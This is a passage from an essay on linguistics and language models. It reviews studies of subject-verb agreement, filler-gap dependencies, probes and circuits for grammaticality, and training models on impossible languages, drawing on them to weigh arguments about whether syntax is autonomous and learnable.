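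Chomsky's thesis is compatible with the networks' success, though. A network that assigns a higher probability to "finds" than to "find" after "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and" has learned a distinction that neither plausible meaning nor familiar word sequences provide. Gulordava and colleagues found that networks that predicted text better also tended to get agreement right more often. We would expect this if grammaticality is irreducible, because predicting English well requires tracking grammar as well as topic. The result is a bigger problem for Adger's claim that sequences are the wrong basis for a theory of grammar, because the networks received only sequences, and any structures they built were learned from those sequences.

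### Whether success depends on particular words

A speaker who learns that "gorp" is a singular noun knows at once to say "the gorp adds nothing" rather than "the gorp add nothing". Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested whether BERT generalises in this way. They trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia, so they knew which subjects and verbs had occurred together in the training text. A learner that had only memorised pairs would have to guess on new ones and be wrong half the time.

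| | Error rate, pairs seen in training | Error rate, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| Nonsense sentences | 15.6% | 17.6% |

BERT was clearly not relying on remembered pairs, but it was sensitive to how often each verb form occurs. In nonsense sentences, it chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the reverse was true. "Combat", which is also a noun, is 102 times as frequent as "combats" in the training text, so "combats" is at a large disadvantage. Wei and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing the frequencies in the training text. They conclude that BERT mostly applies the rule, but often misjudges whether a rare verb form is singular or plural and has trouble overriding a strong preference for a common one.

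A model's preference for the more frequent verb form can hide its sensitivity to agreement. In an invented example, a model gives "combat" 60% of the probability and "combats" 40% after a singular subject, and 99% and 1% after a plural subject. The model favors the wrong form after the singular subject, yet changing the subject from plural to singular multiplies the odds of "combats" by 66. Futrell and Mahowald therefore recommend testing both verb forms after both singular and plural subjects. This shows whether a model is sensitive to the subject, although a speaker who said "The army combat crime" would still be making a mistake.

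Averages over many sentences can also conceal a weakness. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested BERT on 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of nine constructions. BERT did well when nothing came between the subject and the verb, but its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing when a phrase or clause with an attractor separated them, as in "The passion that identifies the sellers binds". It did well on sensible sentences with the same structures. Replacing one word at a time lowered accuracy most when the word was near the verb, even if it belonged to a different clause. BERT's success with attractors therefore depended heavily on familiar combinations of words.

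People also have some trouble with agreement in nonsensical sentences. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022), 270 English speakers chose between the two versions of sensible and nonsensical sentences. They made more errors on the nonsensical ones, especially when the sentence was complex or contained an attractor. When there was an attractor, nonsense generally reduced BERT's accuracy more than theirs. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues conclude that people also rely on meaning for agreement, contrary to the view that agreement is independent of meaning.

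That conclusion confuses competence with performance. To apply the English rule, a listener has to find the subject, and meaning helps because some nouns are unlikely subjects for some verbs, such as "passions" for "bind" or "sellers" for "are identified". Without that help, listeners should make more errors even if the rule mentions only subjects and number. A defender of BERT may explain its errors the same way, but needs separate evidence that BERT has a rule at all. Its success on new subject-verb pairs is some evidence that it does, but its near-chance accuracy on nonsense sentences with attractors suggests that whatever it learned does not extend to every construction.

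### Questions and islands

Questions are a harder test than agreement because the model has to notice that something is missing. In "I know what the guest devoured yesterday", the word "what" stands for the thing devoured, so "devoured" has no object after it. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty position a gap. Each requires the other:

| | With "that" | With "what" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | I know that the guest devoured a pie yesterday. | \*I know what the guest devoured a pie yesterday. |
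| Gap | \*I know that the guest devoured yesterday. | I know what the guest devoured yesterday. |

According to Futrell and Mahowald, Martin Everaert, Chomsky and others claimed in 2015 that statistical methods without some built-in structure could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"

In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2021, published in a journal in 2024), Wilcox, Futrell and Levy tested models with designs like the one in the table. If a model has learned the connection between filler and gap, "yesterday" should be less surprising straight after "devoured" when the sentence contains "what". For example, if its surprisal is 14 bits with "that" and 8 bits with "what", the filler has made the gap 6 bits less surprising. The sentences with an object test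 whether "a pie" becomes more surprising after "what".

The same measure can test whether models are sensitive to islands. In "I know what the host heard the rumour that the guest devoured yesterday", the gap is inside an island. If "what" lowers the surprisal of "yesterday" by only 1 bit there, the model has largely stopped predicting a gap. Wilcox and colleagues found that the filler's effect weakens in this way inside islands. They also found that the models learned that fillers and gaps are connected, that the connection can span any number of clauses, and that it is subject to hierarchical limits.

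A model might expect a gap less strongly inside an island merely because it loses track of the filler in a complicated clause, as processing accounts propose for people. Norwegian offers a way to check, because its speakers accept some questions that English speakers reject, in which the gap is inside an embedded question. In 2023 Anastasia Kobzeva and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on Norwegian kept expecting a gap in those clauses but not in clauses that are islands in Norwegian too. A general memory failure would not follow the grammar of each language. Kobzeva's doctoral thesis, *Learning the (Un)attested*, describes such modelling studies as a challenge to the view that islands require complex innate knowledge.

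Wilcox and colleagues draw that conclusion too. For this structure, they present their results as evidence against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children hear too little language to learn grammar from experience.

### Questions with more than one gap

Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024) that the models had learned only the easier part of the pattern. They examined sentences in which one question word goes with two gaps. In the examples below, "John's talking to" somebody is the subject of "is going to annoy", and subjects are normally islands.

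| Gap after "to" | Gap after "annoy" | Sentence | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | I know who John's talking to Mary is going to annoy. | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy. | Yes |
| Yes | No | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you. | No |
| No | No | I know who John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you. | No |

Linguists call the gap after "to" parasitic because English allows it only if another gap appears outside the subject. A learner who had learned only the rule "one question word, one gap" would misjudge both sentences with a gap after "to". Local word sequences do not help either, since "annoy you" is very common.

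These examples also show that a sentence can be ungrammatical even when its meaning is clear. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you" means that there is someone whose conversation with John will annoy you, and that the speaker knows who that person is, but the sentence is not grammatical in English.

Lan and colleagues' other case is across-the-board movement, in which a question word leaves a gap in both halves of a coordination. "I know which book Ann bought and Bill read" is grammatical, but "I know which book Ann bought and Bill read the newspaper" is not. Here again, a model that predicts only one gap will stop predicting a gap after the first.

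Lan and colleagues found that networks did not adequately learn either of the two constructions from training text roughly the size of a child's experience. One model improved considerably when they added extra examples of both to its training text, so its design was not the main obstacle. They tentatively infer that ordinary text contains too few examples, and that children must bring something of their own to the task.

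Some of the difficulty may lie in the test sentences. "I know who John's talking to" is already complete if "John's" means "John is", so the continuation "is going to annoy" is unexpected for reasons unrelated to parasitic gaps. The sentence is a garden path, and a model that recovers badly from garden paths could fail on it even if it has learned the pattern. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) examines the general problem of how the quality of test sentences affects results.

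Even if the failure is real, it is more relevant to innateness than to autonomy. It shows that these learners need more examples than children do, but not that the bias children bring to learning must be syntactic. A general preference for simple rules might be enough to explain the difference.

### Learning from as much language as a child hears

Children hear perhaps ten million words a year at most, while large models train on billions or trillions, so a large model's success is weak evidence of what a child could learn. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) therefore trained LSTMs and transformers only on speech to children, about 8.5 million words in total.

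The models were tested on how they formed yes-or-no questions. A learner who hears "The dog can run" and "Can the dog run?" could infer either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking can run". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Can the dog that is barking run?", while moving the first one gives "Is the dog that barking can run?" The models predicted ordinary child-directed speech well, but their questions fit the incorrect rule, based on word order, better than the correct one. Children do not appear to go through a stage of forming questions that way.

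In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network a better starting point. Before training it on the same 8.5 million words, they had it practise learning 25,000 artificial languages, each defined by a few simple operations such as repetition and nesting, and adjusted its initial settings so that it would learn the next such language faster. The languages contained no English, so any benefit would come from a general preference for certain kinds of pattern.

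On English, the prepared network predicted text very slightly better than an ordinary one and did slightly better on four collections of minimal pairs, one of them a version of BLiMP. The clearest gain was on repeated structure. For example, the prepared network was often better at distinguishing "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue" from "The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

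Two replies dispute what this achieved. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* argues that the simulations do not support the claim of rapid learning. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, examined an artificial language whose strings are AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, with as many Bs as As. It resembles centre-embedding, where a series of subjects must be followed by the same number of verbs.

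McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on the 25 most frequent strings of each language, and with 1,000 training examples it got a perfect score on this one. Well and colleagues tested longer strings. The training examples contained at most 16 As, and the network correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end. For longer strings, it always predicted the end too early. A hundred times as much training raised the limit only to 45. LSTMs can do better. In a 2001 experiment cited by Linzen and colleagues, one trained on strings with up to ten As generalised to 1,000. The prepared network had generalised beyond its training examples but had not fully learned the rule, and the original test could not detect this.

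McCoy and Griffiths also compared plausible with implausible sentences. They built two sets of minimal pairs with identical structures and different words. The table leaves out the pairs that tested repeated structure.

| | Plausible pairs correct | Implausible pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.2% | 71.2% |
| Prepared network | 73.3% | 72.1% |

The networks were only one or two percentage points less accurate on the implausible pairs, even though they had learned from a few million words of speech addressed to children. If they had been choosing the sentence that described the likelier situation, their accuracy on these pairs should have fallen sharply. Their knowledge of form was therefore largely independent of plausibility, though far from complete.

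Test scores can refute the idea that a network relies only on plausible meaning or on neighbouring words, but they cannot establish that it has a rule that applies regardless of meaning. A collection of separate heuristics, each tied to certain verbs, distances or constructions, could produce the same choices on any finite list of sentences, and BERT's trouble with nonsense and attractors looks rather like the result of such heuristics. Adding more sentences of a familiar kind would not settle the matter, so researchers have to test models on combinations and lengths that the training text never contained, or examine the activations that produce the choices.

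## Whether models represent grammaticality separately

To predict each word, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Hu and colleagues' framework gives a reason to examine them. A string can be improbable because its message is unlikely or because it contains an error, and its probability alone doesn't show which. But a model that predicts text well might represent these two factors separately before combining them. If it does, Katzir was wrong that the distinction between likely and grammatical is foreign to language models, even though they are trained only to predict text.

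### How a linear probe works

A transformer processes a sentence in successive layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every word. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the sentence off one of these lists. To build one, researchers collect the activations for sentences that they have labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. They then give each activation a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum tends to be high for grammatical sentences and low for ungrammatical ones. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's estimate is

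$$p(\text{grammatical} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

This probe is linear because it only adds up weighted activations. A more powerful classifier could work out from the activations which words the sentence contained, and then learn English grammar from the labels. A linear probe is much less able to do that, so its success suggests that the model had already computed the distinction.

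A linear probe can still learn the wrong distinction. *Decoding Probing* (2024) used minimal pairs from BLiMP to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was grammatical. But a probe trained on BLiMP might learn quirks of the templates used to generate the sentences. It is safer to train the probe on one kind of sentence and test it on another.

### Probes trained on damaged sentences

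Wang, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from old books, and damaged each one in one of three ways:

| Damage | Original | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one to five random words | She bursts into tears and walks away. | She bursts into tears fringe and walks away. |
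| Delete one to five words | They allowed this country to be credible. | They allowed to be credible. |
| Shuffle five neighbouring words | Have you been reading Spencer? | you reading Spencer Have been? |

The labels are slightly noisy. When the researchers had another language model check a sample, it accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged versions.

The probe used the activations at the end of the sentence, usually at the final punctuation mark, after the model had processed every word. The researchers trained probes for six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and compared them with length-corrected string probability. They tested both on BLiMP, CoLA (sentences from the linguistics literature with their published judgments) and SyntaxGym (tests of particular constructions). The table gives approximate ranges across the six models.

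| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, correct choices within pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, unpaired sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.51–0.54 | 0.57–0.69 |

The probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much better than probability did when the sentences were unpaired. Their advantage was smaller within pairs, as Hu and colleagues' framework predicts. Comparing sentences within a pair already cancels out the probability of the message, so ignoring the message helps a probe more on unpaired sentences.

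The exceptions fit this explanation. In all six models, comparing probabilities gave the correct answer more often than the probe did on BLiMP's pairs for ellipsis, and on pairs like "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Comparing probabilities also did better on Dutch minimal pairs, with 75 to 86% correct against 69 to 84% for the probe in the four models tested. When the researchers scored the Dutch sentences without pairing them, the probe again did better, though only slightly in three of the models.

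With an AUC of 0.79, even the best probes rank about a fifth of unpaired comparisons incorrectly, so they are far from sorting sentences as speakers do.

The probe might have learned to detect any kind of odd text, because its training errors are crude. Hardly anybody writes "They had to Krenz do it", and damage like this often destroys the meaning as well as the grammar. To check, Wang and colleagues used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. A general detector of oddness should have continued to outperform string probability on these pairs, but the probe did much worse. The researchers also trained probes on BLiMP's subtler errors. Those probes recognised the crudely damaged sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, so the two kinds of error seem to have something in common in the activations.

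The grammaticality probe's scores were only weakly or moderately correlated with string probability (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.47). A different probe, trained to estimate string probability from the activations, explained 51 to 73% of the variation in it. The activations thus contain much information about string probability, but the grammaticality probe measures something else. Adding string probability as an input to the grammaticality probe did not consistently improve it.

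Wang and colleagues also tested the English-trained probes on six other languages. With the largest Gemma model, the probe's AUC was 0.83 for Swedish and 0.65 for Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for string probability. With the smallest Llama model, the probe and string probability tied at 0.57 for Japanese, so the transfer was only partial. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, possibly because most of the models' training text is in English. Rules of English word order would be little help with Japanese, so whatever transfers must be more general than the rules of one language. It might be a signal that the words of a sentence do not fit together in form, whichever rule they break.

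### Setting grammaticality against likelihood

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations of the grammatical sentences, averaged those of the ungrammatical sentences, and subtracted the second average from the first:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}, \qquad g(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

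The result, θ, points from the average activations of ungrammatical sentences to those of grammatical ones. The probe classifies a sentence with activations *x* as grammatical if θ · *x* is above zero. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (4, 2). A new sentence with activations (1, −1) scores 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

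Li and Kim first fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 kinds of contrast. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy exceeded that of a probe fitted with shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the contrasts in the smallest model to 94.0% in the largest, and generally rose with model size. The criterion for success is lenient, since even in five of the models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged about 67% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%.

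The probes also often detected errors when fitted to activations at the word where a sentence first goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes fitted to activations at the word before did not.

To test whether the probes were detecting likelihood, Li and Kim fitted some of them to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on likelihood would learn from these examples to prefer improbable sentences, and would then do badly on ordinary ones. Yet average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. This is better evidence than a weak correlation that the probes don't rely on likelihood, because they stayed about as accurate even when likelihood was a misleading cue in the examples they were fitted to.

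Plausibility also had little effect on the probes' accuracy. Li and Kim fitted probes to the plausible sentences from McCoy and Griffiths's minimal pairs and tested them on the implausible ones. Accuracy was only about one percentage point lower on average.

The probes were not perfectly selective, however. A probe fitted to one grammatical contrast succeeded in 55.9% of tests on grammatical contrasts, nearly all of which differed from the original. It also succeeded in 11.2% of tests on other properties, such as whether a sentence is true or describes a plausible event. Li and Kim conclude that the probe picks up both grammaticality and general acceptability, but mainly grammaticality.

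They then tried to remove the other properties. If φ is the direction that distinguishes, say, plausible from implausible sentences, they subtracted the part of θ that points the same way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \varphi}{\varphi \cdot \varphi}\,\varphi$$

In the example with two activations, if φ is (0, 1), θ changes from (4, 2) to (4, 0), and the second activation no longer affects the result. The adjusted probes detected grammaticality about as well as the original ones. When Li and Kim instead subtracted the average direction of other grammatical contrasts, the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The original probes therefore detect something beyond the other properties Li and Kim measured. That could still include a property they did not measure, such as how closely a sentence resembles edited prose.

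A separate signal of this kind would support the view that grammaticality cannot be reduced to probability. These models learned only to predict text, yet their activations distinguish sentences in a way that matches neither likelihood nor plausibility. The models do learn this distinction from the statistics of text, so a defender of probability could reply that grammaticality is still statistical, only in a more complicated way than string probability. But this would not define grammaticality, because researchers need labelled sentences to find the direction θ, just as they need labels for minimal pairs.

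The models' training text may also have contained such labels. Li and Kim point out that it may include language lessons and papers about grammaticality, even the one that introduced BLiMP. Training a model on text without such material would show whether it develops the same signal from ordinary usage.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe shows that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, but the model may not use that property. Li and Kim acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between their direction and how models represent syntactic structure. To establish one, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

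In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for the part of a model that corresponds to *g*, the variable for grammaticality in Hu and colleagues' equation. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In each of six models, they selected the features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on its grammatical ones, and switched them off. If these features detect errors, switching them off should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences and barely change the probability of grammatical ones.

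Ungrammatical sentences became more probable in 6 to 13 of BLiMP's 13 categories, depending on the model, but the probabilities of grammatical sentences usually changed too. Only one category in one model, GPT-2, clearly passed all the tests, and no feature was common to all 13 categories.

This is the main evidence against a separate grammaticality signal that models use. It is compatible with the probe results, because a probe can combine thousands of activations, while Hardy and Padó switched off a small set of features in one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues found that even small random sets of neurons carried some of the signal, which suggests that the signal is widely spread. Hardy and Padó also acknowledge that the autoencoders may have failed to isolate the right features.

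Alternatively, models may have no general error detector. "The moon emerge" could be improbable just because the components responsible for agreement make "emerges" more likely. The signal that probes detect would then be a by-product of many such failed predictions.

All of these experiments used open models, because researchers need access to the activations, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. Li and Kim's success rates rose with model size, so the most capable current models may represent grammaticality more clearly, but these experiments did not test them.

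### Components that apply particular rules

Evidence of causal use is stronger for individual rules than for grammaticality in general. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced subject-verb agreement through Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters. To complete "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to record that "keys" is plural, carry this information to the end of the phrase, and favour "are". Transformers carry information between words through components called attention heads. The researchers replaced activations from "The key to the cabinet" with the corresponding ones from "The keys to the cabinet" and measured how far the prediction shifted from "is" to "are".

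Just 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the effect. The same components also handled agreement across relative clauses and in sentences from Wikipedia, so this model does not rely on a separate heuristic for each verb or construction. Test scores alone could not have ruled out such heuristics. But the model's remaining errors involved attractors, so the mechanism does not apply the rule perfectly.

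Yao and colleagues also found that the model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, at first using a more diffuse set of neurons. Its accuracy then stayed roughly constant while the mechanism shrank and a different attention head replaced the earlier one. Two versions of the same model can therefore compute agreement differently even when their scores are nearly the same.

Researchers have also studied whether different rules share components. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, they identified the 1% of units in each model that responded most differently to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair. Disabling these units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The effect ranged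 from 0.76 points in one model to 20.91 in another. Earlier in 2025, Xufeng Duan and colleagues found that disabling units with a strong preference for one kind of grammatical contrast made grammatical sentences less predictable to the model.

No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 contrasts, although one was for 52 of them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models have no general-purpose units for syntax. Agreement was the exception, since subject-verb agreement shared units with agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these dogs", and with agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. They describe their analysis as mainly correlational, because they did not test whether the different kinds of agreement depend on the shared units.

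*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the model components that mattered for one grammar based on hierarchical structure overlapped more with those for other hierarchical grammars than with those for grammars based on linear order.

Sentences with gaps also appear to share a mechanism. Linguists have long proposed that questions such as "I know who the man liked" have a structure in common with sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked", because in both the object of "liked" appears earlier. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models treat seven such constructions alike. They trained a procedure to find a direction *a* in the activations that carries the expectation of a gap. They then transferred the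 value along that direction from a source sentence, with activations *s*, to another sentence, with activations *b*:

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

If *a* has length 1, the new activations *b′* match those of the source sentence along *a* and are otherwise unchanged. For example, after "It was clear that the man liked", a model should predict an object such as "the boy". If the transfer works, the model will instead predict that the sentence ends there, as it would after "I know who the man liked". Such transfers worked across the seven constructions, and they worked much better than transfers to control sentences that had no gap.

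Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, warned that a learned direction can fit the training examples too closely. They copied activations between sentences without training anything, and still found that seven constructions with gaps relied on the same few attention heads. Strengthening the components they identified also improved the models' accuracy on acceptability tests. But they found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as the negation in "No guest ate any cake". They suggest that this is because the contexts that allow these words depend on both structure and meaning.

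These mechanisms test whether syntax is self-contained better than the probes do, because they show what a syntactic computation responds to. In Boguraev and colleagues' experiment, the transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even within the same construction, a difference that standard accounts of these constructions do not mention. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15 to 23%, while agreement units overlapped with those for other grammatical contrasts by only 6 to 8%. When the researchers swapped nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences, changing the meaning but not the grammar, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. By this measure, agreement has more in common with word meaning than with the rest of syntax.

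The overlap is weak evidence against self-containedness, for the same reason that shared brain regions are. The effect of the distinction between people and things is harder to dismiss, because it changed the model's predictions. But English uses "who" for people and "what" for things, so a mechanism tied to those words could produce the same effect without using meaning.

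## Whether models can learn grammars that no human language has

A good theory of syntax should also explain why some grammars do not occur. As far as linguists know, no language has a rule that puts an ending on the fourth word after the verb. If a learning system acquires such a rule as easily as it acquires English, then its success with English doesn't explain why human languages lack the rule. Chomsky made this complaint in an email that Yang, Aoyama and colleagues quote in *Anything Goes?* (2025). He imagined a physicist whose whole theory is "Anything goes", which allows everything the laws of nature allow and everything they rule out.

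Adger makes the complaint two-sided and calls it a "Goldilocks argument": probabilistic models are "at once too powerful and not powerful enough". He thought them too weak because an early network had failed to learn agreement, but later networks largely removed that half of the argument. He thinks them too powerful because they easily learn patterns that people never use, such as a verb that always agrees with the nearest noun. This half has three premises and a conclusion:

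1. Some simple patterns occur in no human language.
2. They are missing because people cannot learn them, or can do so only with great difficulty.
3. Statistical learners acquire them as easily as the patterns that do occur.
4. So people's capacity for grammar is not just a capacity for statistical learning.

The most contested claim is that people cannot learn the missing patterns. A pattern might be missing because no language happened to develop it, or because it would make communication harder for listeners. Even Ziv, Lan and Chemla, who defend a version of the argument in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), accept that history and communication explain some of the gaps.

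Direct evidence about people is scarce. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues studied rules that mark negation or agreement by counting words, and found that the brain processes them differently from ordinary rules. Leivada and colleagues point out that this evidence is much narrower than the claims people base on it. A difference in brain activity does not show that a rule is unlearnable. Nobody could ethically raise a child on an impossible language, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) observes, and adults in laboratory experiments already know a language, which may influence how they perform.

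### How people extend a new word order

Culbertson and Adger (2014) describe the experiment that produced "boxes big three" in *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*. They had English speakers extend a new word order from phrases with one modifier, such as "cars blue" or "cars four", to phrases with two. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the participants chose among four translations of phrases like "four blue cars".

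The training phrases fit two grammars. "Cars four blue" keeps the English sequence, in which the numeral comes before the adjective. "Cars blue four" reverses it but keeps the adjective next to the noun, as English does. Participants overwhelmingly chose orders like the second, although English speakers rarely hear an adjective followed by a numeral. Later experiments supported the finding with Thai speakers, who learned to put modifiers before the noun instead of after it.

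The result is strong evidence against explaining word order by transitions between word classes, but much weaker evidence that any order is unlearnable. The participants were choosing between two orders they had never encountered. They avoided noun, demonstrative, numeral, adjective, which is far less common than noun, adjective, numeral, demonstrative but does occur in some languages. *With or Without a System*, which studies word order through gestures, notes that adults in simple experiments very easily learn even very rare orders. A preference could still shape languages over many generations, but Adger's argument needs a stronger limit than a preference.

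The preference might also come from meaning. Culbertson and Adger themselves describe it as a preference for word orders that mirror how the meanings combine, with "blue" applying to cars and "four" to blue cars. In *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, Culbertson and Simon Kirby attribute the pattern to a general bias towards simplicity. If they are right, people do use structure here, but something outside syntax explains that structure.

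### Training models on altered English

In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on systematically altered versions of it. They trained five models on each version and measured perplexity, which comes from the average surprisal of each word or word part:

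$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\text{average surprisal in bits}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The table shows how the main alterations change an invented sentence, "He cleans his very messy room".

| Alteration | Example | Perplexity compared with unaltered English |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, different each time | very room He messy cleans his | Highest |
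| One fixed reordering for each sentence length | messy He room his very cleans | Next highest |
| Fixed reordering within groups of three | his He cleans room very messy | Moderately higher |
| Every other word, then the rest | He his messy cleans very room | Moderately higher |
| Whole sentence reversed | room messy very R his cleans He | Slightly higher |
| Reversed after a random point | He cleans his R room messy very | Slightly higher |
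| Verb ending moved four words to the right | He clean his very messy room S | Very slightly higher |

The R marks a random point in the sentence, and the S marks a singular verb. To keep the comparisons fair, Kallini and colleagues added the same markers to the English baseline, with the S directly after the verb.

Unaltered English always had the lowest perplexity, so the claim that models learn everything equally well was wrong for GPT-2. But the models did learn the counting rule. They predicted the S four words after the verb, though less confidently than the control model predicted it directly after the verb. Kallini and colleagues also swapped activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and found that all the models carried the subject's number forward in much the same way, though the control model learned to do so earlier.

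The size of the gap depends heavily on the alteration, and some alterations would be hard for any learner. Suppose that a rule *T* rearranges each sentence *s* in a way that someone could undo. A perfect predictor of the new language would give each rearranged sentence the probability of the original:

$$P_T(T(s)) = P(s)$$

If a reversible rule turns English into a new language, that language is exactly as predictable as English to anyone who has worked out the rule, so any extra difficulty comes from the learner. Nobody can undo a random shuffle, so randomly shuffled text is less predictable even for a perfect predictor. High perplexity on such text therefore doesn't show whether a model has human-like preferences. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) goes further and argues that random strings have no structure and so are not a language.

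A model could in principle learn a separate reordering for every sentence length, but it would have to learn dozens of unrelated rules. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the impossible languages models struggle with are just complex or random, and that the ones they learn easily are evidence against models as theories of human language. Kallini and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which is that GPT-2 learns best when words that help predict each other are close together. Shuffling a sentence separates such words, while reversing it leaves the distances between them unchanged. This would explain why reversal makes so little difference, but the preference is for nearby words, not syntactic structure.

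Another problem, which the linguist Tim Hunter raised in 2025, is that Kallini and colleagues did not compare their impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. A rule that places an S directly after the verb is as much about linear position as one that places it four words later. The result therefore shows that GPT-2 learns rules that span a short distance more easily than rules that span a long one, but not that it favours rules about phrases over rules about counting, the contrast that matters most to generative linguists.

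### More languages and larger models

Two groups extended the experiment beyond English and reached opposite conclusions. Yang and colleagues took the same content in 12 languages and altered each language by reversing it or shuffling it in fixed ways. Throughout training, each real language had a lower perplexity than all its altered versions, with one exception. Swapping each pair of neighbouring words in Italian gave a very slightly lower perplexity than real Italian, by an amount that could be chance.

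Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn on average in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Most of the learning curves nearly coincided.

| Alteration | Languages in which the real version was easier |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | 8 of 9 |
| First and third words swapped | 2 of 9 |
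| Whole sentence reversed | 2 of 9 |

Both groups found that swapping neighbours usually makes a language harder to learn, but they disagree about full reversal. A smaller experiment in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that reversed text was much harder to learn, with an average prediction error of 1.81 compared with 0.83 for natural language, but it used only one training run for each. Ziv and colleagues list differences that might explain the conflict, such as how each group divided text into units and adjusted the learning rate. They argue that if ease of learning explained which languages exist, it should not depend on such choices. This is a fair criticism of Kallini's method, but it also limits what Ziv and colleagues can conclude from their own negative result.

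Both groups also tested whether all real languages are easier for models than all altered ones, and found that they are not. Yang and colleagues found that Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three, and Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied more between languages than between versions of the same language. This is a weak objection to models, because perplexity also depends on things like how a language builds its words. GPT-2's higher perplexity on Arabic than on Chinese doesn't imply that Arabic is a less possible human language.

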